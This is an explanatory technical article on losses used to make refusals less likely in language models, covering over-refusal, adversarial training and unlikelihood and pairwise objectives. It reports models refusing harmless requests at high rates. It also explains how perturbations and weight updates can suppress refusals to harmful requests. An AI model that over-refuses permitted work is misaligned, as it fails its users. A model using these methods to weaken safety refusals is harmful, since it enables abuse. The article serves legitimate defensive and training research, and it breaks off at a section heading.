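# Losses that suppress refusals in language models, and why they can damage the text

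## Refusals, log-probabilities and the reasons for training against refusals

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, which makes refusals such as "I cannot help with that" highly probable responses to those requests. Researchers sometimes want to make these refusals less likely. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what the trainer wants, so the obvious choice is a loss that falls as the refusal becomes less probable. But this loss specifies only what to avoid, so a useful answer, a reworded refusal and a string of random words all satisfy it equally well.

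### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

The pieces are *tokens*: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, takes the words so far and assigns a probability distribution over the possible next words. To generate text, the system picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the context and computes a new distribution. Each choice depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole text y in reply to a prompt x is a product:

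p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A model that predicts the next token is therefore also a model that scores whole texts, an equivalence that Heintz (2026) points out in a university lecture. Take the refusal sentence "I cannot help with that", with one token per word and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the text before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
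| I | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| cannot | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| help | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| with | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| that | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| Whole sentence | about 0.73 (product) | about −0.31 (sum) |

Most of the uncertainty in a refusal is in the first token. Once the model has written "I cannot", the rest is almost entirely predictable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property when it restricts its analysis of refusal training to the first token, citing earlier work which found that this token largely determines whether the model refuses.

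Logarithms are used because they turn a product of probabilities into a sum, which is easier to differentiate, and keep the numbers within a computer's range. A reply of 200 tokens at probability 0.5 each has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, but its log-probability is about −139. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *EVOREFUSE* that direct estimates of how likely a model is to refuse are numerically unstable because any specific reply has such a low likelihood. A log-probability is zero for a text that is certain and negative for any other, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

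### Logits, softmax and one step of training

The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, a *logit*, which can be any real number. The *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose only three tokens could start the reply to "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. "I" starts the refusal sentence, "Use" and "Run" start answers, and their logits are 2.1, 0 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. These must add up to one, so if the probability of "I" falls, the other two must rise by the same total amount. With only two candidates, softmax reduces to the *sigmoid* function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), which gives the probability of one candidate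 when a is its logit minus the other's. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) is about 0.12.

The standard loss for training a model to write a text is *cross-entropy*, which for a single target text is its negative log-probability. It is about 0.31 for the refusal sentence in the table, and it would be zero if the model were certain to write exactly that sentence. In a *gradient step*, the trainer computes the slope of the loss with respect to every adjustable number in the model and moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the target token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gives that token.

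If the target in the Python example is "Use", a step of size 1 raises its logit from 0 to about 0.90 and lowers "I" to 1.30 and "Run" to −0.10. The new probabilities are 0.35 for "Use", 0.52 for "I" and 0.13 for "Run". "Run" gained probability even though its logit fell, because the logit for "I" fell much further. In a real network, the step changes the logits indirectly, by changing the weights, and the side effects are less predictable. But a loss that has a target token still moves most of the freed probability to that token. If the loss has no target, something else has to determine where the freed probability goes.

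Developers also use cross-entropy to teach a model to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a mix of ordinary questions with answers and harmful requests with refusals. According to earlier work summarised by Lu and colleagues, refusals in about 5% of the training pairs are often enough to produce safe responses to roughly 95% of harmful prompts. Because models learn to refuse so easily, they also refuse requests that developers did not intend them to refuse.

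### Two defensive reasons to make refusals less likely

*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same definition in its instructions to an automatic grader. Lu and colleagues give the Python question as an example, since "kill" and "how to kill a python" look alarming out of context. Wu and colleagues use a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode with flavour" at a party.

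How often models refuse harmless prompts varies widely. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and Airavata-7B refused 40.70%. Some models that take audio input refuse even more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports refusal rates of 48.80% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.40% for MiMo-V2-Omni on spoken requests that only seem harmful.

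Fixing over-refusal might also make a model comply with harmful requests. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and producing unsafe content on toxic ones (r = −0.032). Airavata-7B refused often but still complied unsafely with 11.70% of the toxic prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both failures (0.80% and 0.16%), so low over-refusal is compatible with safety. However, comparing finished models cannot show what happens when someone reduces refusals in one of them.

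Fixing over-refusal may not require teaching the model anything new. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model over-refuses, tokens that would begin a real answer are still among its candidates for the next token, but the model does not select them. If that holds generally, the task is to shift probability from the refusal to an answer that is already available.

The other defensive reason looks odd at first: a developer makes refusals less likely for a moment in order to make them harder to dislodge. *Adversarial training* alternates between simulating an attacker and teaching the model to resist. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, apply it to models that read both images and text, in a defence named SafeMLLM. One round has two steps:

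1. **Attack step.** The weights stay fixed. The trainer searches for a change to the input, a *perturbation*, under which the model becomes more likely to give an affirmative reply to a harmful request and less likely to refuse.
2. **Defence step.** The perturbation stays fixed. The trainer updates the weights so that the model refuses the harmful request in spite of the perturbation, and adds a loss on ordinary questions so that it goes on answering those.

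The next attack step then has to find a new weakness in the updated model. In SafeMLLM, the perturbation is numerical noise in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input inside the network, so a user could not type it.

Only the attack step lowers refusals, and the quality of the simulated attack matters to the defender. If the perturbation just makes the model produce gibberish, a refusal becomes unlikely, but so does any harmful answer, and the defence step then trains against an input that posed very little threat. Yin and colleagues avoid directly minimising the log-probability of a predefined refusal for this reason.

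### Changing the weights or changing the input

A gradient step can change either the weights or the input, and the same loss can have very different consequences in the two cases. Jurafsky and Martin note that an ordinary prompt changes the context and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes from the context) but not the weights. A perturbation also leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the original model. If the attack step produces nonsense, the harm is limited to one poor training example.

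Changes to the weights persist and affect every prompt. An update that makes "I cannot help with that" less likely after the Python question also alters, to some degree, the reply to a question about cooking. Fine-tuning to repair over-refusal and the defence step of adversarial training both carry this risk, which is why SafeMLLM includes its loss on ordinary questions in the defence step. Garbled text under a perturbed input is therefore not direct evidence of lasting damage to the model, and intact prose after a weight update does not prove that perturbing the input under the same loss would also leave the prose intact.

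### Why one refusal sentence is a poor stand-in for refusal

Whichever of the two the trainer changes, the loss needs some text to represent refusal. A single refusal sentence takes the least compute, because one pass of the network over it yields all its token probabilities. But the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a trainer can make it very low by lowering any one of them. Suppose that in the table above the probability of the last token, "that", drops from 0.99 to 0.0001 and nothing else changes. The log-probability of the sentence falls from −0.31 to about −9.5, a large apparent improvement. Yet the model still begins its reply with "I cannot help with" about 74% of the time, and probably follows it with "this" instead of "that".

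Real models vary their refusals far more than that. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 responses to harmful requests from 16 models. Some of the older models had a stock phrase. GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without any reason, and 72% of those were identical. Llama-3.1-8B's stock phrase was "I can't fulfill that request." Newer models mostly gave reasons fitted to the request. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in only 0–4%, so a loss built around "I'm sorry" would have become outdated within two years. About one refusal in ten contained no phrase that directly negated the requested action. All these figures come from harmful requests, and mistaken refusals could be worded differently.

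Some of the change is deliberate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. It is hard to choose a sentence to represent the partial answer, or to say whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

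A better measure adds up many phrasings. Lu and colleagues, whose own method for reducing over-refusal works on the model's internal representations of prompts, define in their appendix a set S of refusal phrases and sum the probabilities:

P_refuse(x) = Σ p(y | x), over all y in S

The set includes "I cannot", "I'm not able", "My apologies" and "It is illegal". The sum can reveal a drift toward refusal before any refusal appears in the output. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture that included refusals, and during training they tracked the refusal probability for an ordinary request to describe what happens when a hurricane forms. It reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

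That figure may count some replies twice because entries in the set overlap. The set contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", and every reply that opens with the longer phrase also opens with the shorter one. If the shorter phrase has a probability of 0.10 and continues into the longer one 60% of the time, a plain sum gives 0.16, but the true total is 0.10. Dropping every phrase that begins with another phrase in the set would fix this, but the set would still include "No," and "It is not recommended to", both of which can open a helpful answer to a question about Python processes.

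Fixed phrases have some use. Lu and colleagues compared their keyword filter, a related tool that looks for refusal words in finished replies, with two language models acting as judges. For one baseline model, the filter and the two judges gave compliance rates of 0.73, 0.74 and 0.72 on the XSTest benchmark. On another benchmark, OKTest, the rates were 0.75, 0.84 and 0.76, so the judges disagreed with each other about as much as with the filter. Al Hasan and Biswas, who studied models from many developers, considered rule-based classifiers insufficient for soft refusals and partial help, and used language models as judges throughout.

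Wu and colleagues estimate the probability of refusal without the list. Any reply may count as a refusal, so they define this probability as a sum over all possible replies, with each reply's probability weighted by the chance that it is a refusal. Because the sum can't be computed exactly, they sample replies, score each one with a separate classifier, and optimise an approximate lower bound on the log of the refusal probability. This takes several full generations per prompt, whereas scoring a refusal sentence takes a single pass.

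## What happens when the only aim is to make one sentence unlikely

The simplest way to train against refusals is to pick one refusal sentence and minimise its log-probability. Researchers who study *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, call this gradient ascent because it increases the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training reduces. *Plain unlikelihood* describes the aim better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that this kind of loss has no lower bound and specifies no target. Even so, we can use basic calculus to work out where the freed probability goes, at least for a single token.

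### The gradient for one token

Take one position in the reply and call the refusal token r. By the definition of softmax, its log-probability is

log p_r = z_r − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of this loss is 1 − p_r with respect to the refusal token's own logit and −pᵢ with respect to the logit of any other token i. These are the cross-entropy slopes with their signs reversed. A descent step of size η moves each logit against its slope:

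- the refusal token's logit falls by η(1 − p_r)
- every other token's logit rises by η pᵢ

The loss pushes the refusal token down weakly while the token is nearly certain and strongly once it is rare. At a probability of 0.99 the slope is 0.01, and at 0.01 it is 0.99. Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, derives the same slopes and criticizes the gradient for vanishing when the model is confident and exploding when it is not. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the gradient as 1/p times the slope of p. They attribute excessive unlearning to the factor 1/p, which gives the most weight to tokens that training has already suppressed.

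The gradient on a token's logit levels off as the token becomes rarer, rather than exploding. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, which grows as p falls, but the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks about as fast. Their product is 1 − p, so the gradient approaches its maximum of 1 and stays near it however rare the token becomes.

Suppose four tokens could open the reply to "How do I kill a Python process?" "Sorry" begins a refusal, "Sure" and "Here" begin answers, and the fourth is a stray token that makes no sense there. With a step size of 5, which is large enough to make the changes visible, the first step lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 0.5 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Repeating the step gives:

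| Step | Sorry | Sure | Here | Stray token | Loss (log p of "Sorry") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.016 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.027 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.89 | 0.079 | 0.013 | −3.97 |
| 4 | 0.000002 | 0.998 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 | −13.2 |

During the first two steps, all three alternatives to "Sorry" gain probability. From the third step on, only "Sure" gains, while "Here", the stray token and "Sorry" all lose probability.

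### Why the runner-up gains most

This concentration is the *squeezing effect*. To see why it must happen, write the new probability of a token as its old probability times exp(Δzᵢ) / Z, where Δzᵢ is the change in its logit and

Z = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δzⱼ)

Z is the average of the exponentials, weighted by the old probabilities. A token gains probability if its own exponential is above Z and loses probability if it is below. The refusal token is the only one whose logit falls, so its exponential is the smallest and it must lose. The most likely of the other tokens has the largest logit rise, so it must gain. Any token in between may gain or lose. In the first step of the example, Z is about 0.67, so every token whose logit rose gained. In the third step, Z is about 2.3, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than 0.85. "Sure" rose by 1.77 and gained, while "Here" rose by only 0.54 and lost.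 For small steps, all the other tokens gain as long as the refusal token has more than half of the probability.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on a paper by Ren and Sutherland, states the same two guarantees and offers an intuition for them. Softmax divides each token's exponentiated logit by the total for all tokens, so training can make the refusal token less likely by enlarging that total as well as by lowering the token's own logit. The exponential function is steepest at the largest logit, so raising the most likely other token's logit enlarges the total most for a given change. The thesis adds that the squeeze is worse when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, as it usually is in a trained model, and when the suppressed token is already improbable.

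Small experiments show the same effect. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a toy classifier with three classes on class 0 for ten epochs and then pushed down class 1. Class 2 lost probability along with class 1, and only class 0 gained. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect with a softmax and no neural network, and finds it most extreme when the target is already improbable. The update then almost stops, with a maximum change of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. According to *SPS* (2026), pushing down a token of negligible probability hardly affects that token and mainly enlarges the softmax total, which lowers the probability of nearly every other token. The table shows something similar after the fourth step, since a fifth would move no probability by more than 0.002 but would widen the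 gap between the logits of "Sorry" and "Sure" by another 10. Squeezing also appears in full-size language models, mostly in experiments that train on pairs of replies.

This matters for the choice of refusal sentence. Suppose the fourth token in the example is "Apologies" and the trainer's refusal sentence begins with it, but the model nearly always refuses with "Sorry". One step of the same size on "Apologies" raises "Sorry" from 0.90 to about 0.999 and cuts "Sure" from 0.06 to about 0.001. The loss falls steeply, but the model refuses more often. A trainer who targets "I'm sorry" in a recent model that rarely apologises risks the same result.

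The guarantees above cover one step at one position. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied whole training runs on two small Llama models, using a damped loss related to plain unlikelihood. They collected the finished model's replies and checked at intervals during the 70 training steps whether the current update made those replies more likely. It did at every checkpoint. So a loss without a target can still move a model steadily toward particular replies. But the test can't show that those replies were good, because it uses whatever the finished model wrote.

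### Where nonsense comes from

Nothing so far explains why the model produces gibberish. When the logits can move independently, every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's probability, so those tokens keep their order. The stray token starts behind "Sure" and cannot overtake it. If nothing else were involved, plain unlikelihood would turn "Sorry" into "Sure" and the reply would read well.

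But a trainer changes the weights or the input, and the logits only follow. For a small step, the changes are

Δz = −η K g

where g is the list of slopes derived above and K is a matrix that describes how the adjustable numbers tie the logits together. Free logits correspond to a K that leaves g as it is. Any other K can send the update in a different direction, a point that *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* lists among the limitations of its own analysis.

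Suppose, as an extreme case, that the only available perturbation lowers the logit of "Sorry" and raises the logit of the stray token by the same amount, leaving "Sure" and "Here" alone. Making the perturbation larger always lowers the loss, so descent keeps enlarging it. Once both logits have shifted by 5, the probability of "Sorry" is 0.4%, "Sure" has dropped from 6% to 4%, and the stray token is at 94%. A real perturbation can move the logits in many more ways, but nothing in the loss favours the ones that lead to sensible text. A perturbation also affects the whole reply, because it changes the context the model uses to compute every later token.

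Weight updates spread to other contexts in a similar way. According to the thesis, the damage to another context depends on how severe the squeeze was, how similar the two contexts are, and how confident the model currently is in the other text. The thesis uses a simplified model in which each context is a fixed list of features and only the last layer learns. In that model, changing the logits in one context changes those in another in proportion to how much their features overlap.

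Suppose the overlap between the start of the reply and a point in the middle of a later sentence is one half. The four steps in the table raise the logit of "Sure" by about 7.1 at the start of the reply, so they raise it by about 3.6 at the later point. If "Sure" had a 1% chance of appearing there, it now has about a 26% chance. If it had started at one in 100,000, four more steps would make it the most likely token at that point. A reply could then open sensibly and break down into a repeated word. The overlap is invented, and real networks change their features during training, but the example shows how the text can become nonsense even when the runner-up is fluent.

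The extra steps happen because the loss has no lower bound. Cutting a refusal's probability from 1 to one in a million lowers the loss by 13.8. Cutting it further to one in a trillion lowers the loss by another 13.8, although no user would notice the difference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this in an unlearning experiment on Llama-2-7B. They tracked how strongly each group of layers contributed to the forgetting and to the damage elsewhere. Late in training, most layers' contributions shrank toward zero, but the output layer's stayed large. They suggest that this layer kept lowering the unbounded loss by rescaling its outputs.

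Because the loss has no lower bound, its average is also hard to interpret. If one refusal has a log-probability of −30 and another has −0.1, the average is about −15, which looks like success even though the second refusal still has a probability of about 90%.

### Breaking the sentence in the wrong place

A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so cutting any token's probability by the same factor lowers the loss equally, whether or not it prevents the refusal. In "I cannot help with that", cutting the first token's probability from 0.80 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 4.38, and so does cutting the last token's from 0.99 to about 0.0124. The first change removes the refusal, but after the second, the model still refuses about as often and just ends the sentence differently.

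If each logit can change independently, plain unlikelihood starts by changing mostly the first token, which is the right place to start. The slope at each position is 1 − p, so the pushes on the five tokens are 0.20, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The first push is the largest because the model is least certain of the first token. If the model opened with "I" 99% of the time, the push on "I" would be no stronger than the push on "that". With shared weights or a perturbation, the outcome also depends on which logits are easiest to move. And because the push never ends, the loss keeps pushing down the later tokens even after the first token's probability is close to zero.

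Making a token unlikely does more visible harm if the token is part of a word, because the next most likely token may complete a different word or none at all.

### A loss with a floor

*Bounded unlikelihood* minimises −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. The loss approaches zero as p does and cannot become negative. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to deal with repetition. When the paper's language model always output the most likely next token, 43% of its four-word sequences were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Penalising tokens in repeated phrases brought this down to 13%, and two forms of the penalty together brought it to 5%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, hardly changed, going from 24.6 to 24.3 with the first method and to 25.4 with both.

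However, Welleck and colleagues always combined the penalty with ordinary training on real text. Their results show that bounded unlikelihood works alongside a loss that has a target, but not what it does alone.

The slope of the bounded loss is p_r for the refusal token and −p_r pᵢ / (1 − p_r) for any other token. Both are the slopes of plain unlikelihood multiplied by p_r / (1 − p_r). For a single token, then, the two losses push in exactly the same direction, and only the strength differs:

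| Probability of the refusal token | Push on its logit, plain | Push on its logit, bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Starting from the same four tokens and with the same step size, one step of bounded unlikelihood lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.90 to 0.01 and leaves "Sure" at 0.86 and "Here" at 0.11. Three more steps change little, ending with "Sorry" at about 0.008, "Sure" at 0.88 and "Here" at 0.10. Four steps of plain unlikelihood, by contrast, nearly wiped out "Here". With the floor, the loss pushes strongly while the refusal is likely and hardly at all afterwards.

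Other researchers have made the same kind of correction by weighting the plain unlikelihood loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues multiply each token's loss by a power of its current probability. *CALIBURN* (2026) uses a weight that grows with the token's probability, so the loss adds little further penalty to tokens with low probability.

The floor does not control where the probability goes, since it leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. Yang's experiments illustrate this. He trains a model toward a copy of its own predictions in which the unwanted token has probability zero and the other tokens share its former probability. The gradient of this loss works out to be identical to that of bounded unlikelihood. He applied it to Llama-2-7B to remove facts about invented authors. Asked where one of them was born, the model repeated "Honorable member" over and over. Asked about the same author's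 books, it named different ones in fluent English. It still answered questions about *Romeo and Juliet* and the Eiffel Tower correctly. Yang counts meaningless text about a forgotten author as successful unlearning, but it would be a failure if the aim were to repair a mistaken refusal.

The floor can also make the problem with sentences worse. On "I cannot help with that", bounded unlikelihood pushes the five tokens with strengths 0.80, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, so "I" gets the weakest push. Cutting the probability of "that" to 0.0124 lowers the loss by 4.6, while cutting the probability of "I" to 0.01 lowers it by only 1.6. To reach the floor, training has to make all five tokens unlikely, including "with" after "help". A helpful reply such as "I can help with that" uses many of the same words in nearly the same context.

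Instead of penalising repeated phrases, Welleck and colleagues tried penalising randomly chosen tokens of the model's own text. Penalising 10% of the tokens cut repetition from 43% to 25% when the model always chose the most likely next token. Penalising 90% left repetition at 43% and halved the number of different tokens the model used, from 10,600 to 5,300, although repetition did fall with beam search, a method that compares several candidate continuations. Penalising almost everything a model writes therefore seems a crude method, even when each penalty has a floor and ordinary training continues alongside.

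In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) studied a case closer to that of a refusal sentence. They applied the bounded loss to every token of replies that contradicted what a speaker had said earlier, and trained on coherent replies at the same time. In a related experiment on long answers, they used the loss to reduce repetition. As they increased its weight, repetition fell smoothly, and perplexity rose only at very high weights.

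Later papers disagree about the side effects. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) argues that the token-level loss can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens, which follows directly from the slopes. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) goes further and argues that training can lower the correct token's probability. That argument assumes that training will shrink the gradient by whatever means, and the slopes do not support it in the simplest case, with one penalised token and equal weights on the two losses. In that case, the correct token's logit rises at every step, and by more than any other token's, so its probability must rise too. This happens because of the loss on the correct token. Without that loss, the most likely alternative gains probability, whether or not it is correct.

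A more direct way to avoid broken sentences is to choose which tokens the loss applies to. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) argues that only a small share of the tokens in a text carry what the trainer wants to remove, and that structural tokens mostly add noise to the gradient, so it gives the first group more weight in the loss. Yang left out the first token of every answer, initially through a programming error, and kept doing so because results improved. He reasons that the first token reflects the style of a response more than the facts in it. With refusals, the trainer wants to change the opening, so the same reasoning suggests keeping the first token in the loss and leaving out "with" and "that".

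### When plain unlikelihood should do little harm

The derivation suggests that plain unlikelihood is fairly safe when a fluent answer is already the runner-up and training stops early. In the example, two steps lower the probability of "Sorry" to 0.51 and raise that of "Sure" to 0.35, with less than 0.03 on the stray token. *Please refuse to answer me!* found that the beginnings of real answers were still among the candidates when a model refused by mistake, which gives some reason to expect a usable runner-up in such cases. A trainer can check for one before training by listing the most likely tokens at the start of the reply.

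The runner-up on the list may be another refusal, in which case the squeezing effect moves probability from one refusal to another. Even an opening that looks like an answer can be misleading. Li and colleagues, who classified how models refuse, describe refusals that open with an explanation of the problem before the first refusing phrase. In 2024, researchers reported that a model optimised against a list of refusals still refused, but in an archaic style.

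The advice to stop early is consistent with practice in unlearning. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) says that plain unlikelihood often works on small datasets, but that trainers usually limit it to a few passes over the data because longer training can make the model unusable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the gains from plain unlikelihood could exceed the damage to other text when they limited the extent of unlearning. Neither result concerns refusals, and a model may have to change more to forget a fact than to start its reply differently.

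Keeping each change small also helps. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller step size for the text it suppresses than for the text it retains. For a perturbation, the equivalent is a limit on its size. Both reduce how far the logits in other contexts can drift, but if training goes on long enough, a smaller step only delays the damage.

Stopping at the right moment is hard because the loss pushes harder as the refusal becomes less likely. A model that refuses 99% of the time barely changes in the first steps, which may tempt a trainer to use larger ones. In the example, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.51 to 0.019 in one step and to 0.000002 in the next. Some adversarial training methods therefore switch the loss off once it passes a preset cut-off. Without a cut-off, the trainer has to read sampled replies during training, because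 the loss keeps improving whether or not the replies are good.

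## How a pairwise loss works and where it can fail

Plain unlikelihood needs one text, the refusal sentence. A *pairwise loss* needs two, the refusal sentence r and an affirmative reply c that the trainer would rather see. For the Python question, r could be "I cannot help with that" and c could be "Use the kill command". If p_c and p_r are the probabilities of the two texts, the loss is

L = −log σ(log p_c − log p_r)

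The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*, m. It is negative as long as the refusal is the more probable of the two.

### The loss and its gradient

The sigmoid of m is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), and e⁻ᵐ equals p_r / p_c. Substituting gives σ(m) = p_c / (p_c + p_r), the chance of getting c if the model could write only one of these two texts. The negative logarithm of that is

L = log(1 + p_r / p_c)

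The ratio is never negative, so the loss has a floor at zero.

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(m)). Call the size of this slope w:

w = p_r / (p_c + p_r)

Since the margin is log p_c − log p_r, the chain rule gives

∇L = −w ∇log p_c + w ∇log p_r

A descent step therefore pulls c up and pushes r down, and w multiplies both effects.

| Margin | Refusal compared with affirmative reply | Loss | w |
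|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 148 times as probable | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | equally probable | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/148 as probable | 0.007 | 0.007 |

### Why the fading weight limits the damage

Plain unlikelihood pushes weakly on a refusal token when it is near-certain and hardest once it is rare. The weight w in the pairwise loss reverses this, since it is close to 1 while the refusal dominates and close to 0 once the affirmative reply does. If the refusal's log-probability falls by 5, raising the margin from 5 to 10, the pairwise loss drops by less than 0.007, whereas the plain unlikelihood loss drops by 5.

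The pairwise loss also changes fewer logits at the position where the two replies diverge. The margin between the two tokens there is the difference of their logits, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. A gradient step of size η on the logits therefore raises the affirmative token's logit by ηw, lowers the refusal token's by ηw and leaves the others unchanged. Tokens that the replies share before this point also cancel, so for "I can help" and "I cannot help", the loss has zero gradient on the logits for "I".

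This example uses the four opening tokens from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.90 for "Sorry", 0.06 for "Sure", 0.03 for "Here" and 0.01 for a stray token, and the same step size of 5. With "Sure" as the preferred token and "Sorry" as the rejected one, the weight w starts at 0.94. After one step, the probability of "Sure" is 0.993 and that of "Sorry" is 0.001. The weight has also fallen to about 0.001, so the next seven steps change almost nothing. Over all eight steps, the logit of "Sure" rises by about 4.7, compared with about 27 under plain unlikelihood.

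The difference affects later text. If the overlap between the start of the reply and a later point is one half, the pairwise loss raises a token's probability at the later point from one in 100,000 to about one in 10,000, whereas plain unlikelihood makes the same token the most likely one there.

Once the two replies diverge, their contexts differ and the softmax totals no longer cancel. At each later position in the refusal, the loss acts like plain unlikelihood multiplied by w, including the squeezing effect. The fading weight limits how long this effect lasts but does not change its direction.

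Some experimental evidence suggests that the weight matters. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared their weighted pairwise method with a baseline that raised the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowered that of the rejected one at constant strength. The baseline worked well enough to steer the sentiment of film reviews, but it failed at summarizing Reddit posts. The two summaries from it in the paper consist mostly of the word "when" repeated dozens of times. This baseline had a target text, so a target alone does not guarantee readable output. But the experiment is not a clean test of the loss above, because the weight in their method also contains a frozen reference model, and removing the weight removed that model too.

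A trainer can also limit a constant-strength loss by hand. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses the unweighted difference of log-probabilities in one of its methods and adds preset cut-offs that shrink the gradient by a factor of 1,000. The pairwise loss has a built-in, gradual cut-off whose position depends on the pair of texts.

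### Only the ratio counts

Suppose after training p_c is 10⁻⁶ and p_r is 10⁻⁹. The ratio p_r/p_c is 0.001, so the loss is about 0.001, which looks like success. But 99.9999% of the probability lies on texts that are neither c nor r, and the loss would be the same whether those texts were good answers, other refusals or nonsense.

A tiny p_c is normal for a long answer, since any particular 200-token answer has a minute probability even when the model is working well. But if c is a short opening such as "Use the kill command", a tiny p_c is alarming because the model has almost stopped producing the reply that the trainer chose.

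If the logits at the point of divergence could move independently, training would raise only the affirmative token's logit, so that token's probability would have to rise. As with plain unlikelihood, the loss can fail when shared weights or a perturbation move several logits together. The extreme perturbation from the previous section, which lowers "Sorry" and raises the stray token by the same amount, also satisfies the pairwise loss. Suppose the logits can also move in a second direction, which lowers "Sorry" and raises "Sure" by one each per unit. One unit in this direction widens the margin between the two tokens by 2, while one unit in the original direction widens it by 1, so gradient descent moves twice as far in the second direction.

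| | Sorry | Sure | Here | Stray token | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Only the stray-token direction is available | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Both directions are available | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last two rows have the same margin and the same loss, but one model opens with a sensible word and the other with a stray token. When a sensible direction exists, the pairwise loss favours it. At the start, the advantage is a factor of 2, compared with about 1.5 for plain unlikelihood. If no such direction exists, the second text in the loss does not protect against stray tokens.

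*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that driving the rejected reply's probability to zero gives the lowest loss, whatever happens to the preferred reply. The paper illustrates this with a map of the loss for a model that starts with a probability of 0.4 on the preferred reply and 0.1 on the rejected one. Cho, Oh and colleagues add that the logarithm is steepest near zero, so the rejected reply comes to dominate training.

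This second argument is misleading for the opening token, because the loss moves the two logits by equal amounts, but it holds better for later tokens. If each token of the affirmative reply has reached probability 0.9 and each token of the refusal has fallen to 0.1, the loss pushes each reply logit up with strength 0.1w and each refusal logit down with strength 0.9w. The loss therefore keeps pushing the refusal down after its upward push on the reply has weakened. Because the two share weights, this can also lower the reply's probability, which researchers who train on pairs call *likelihood displacement*.

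### Adding an anchor

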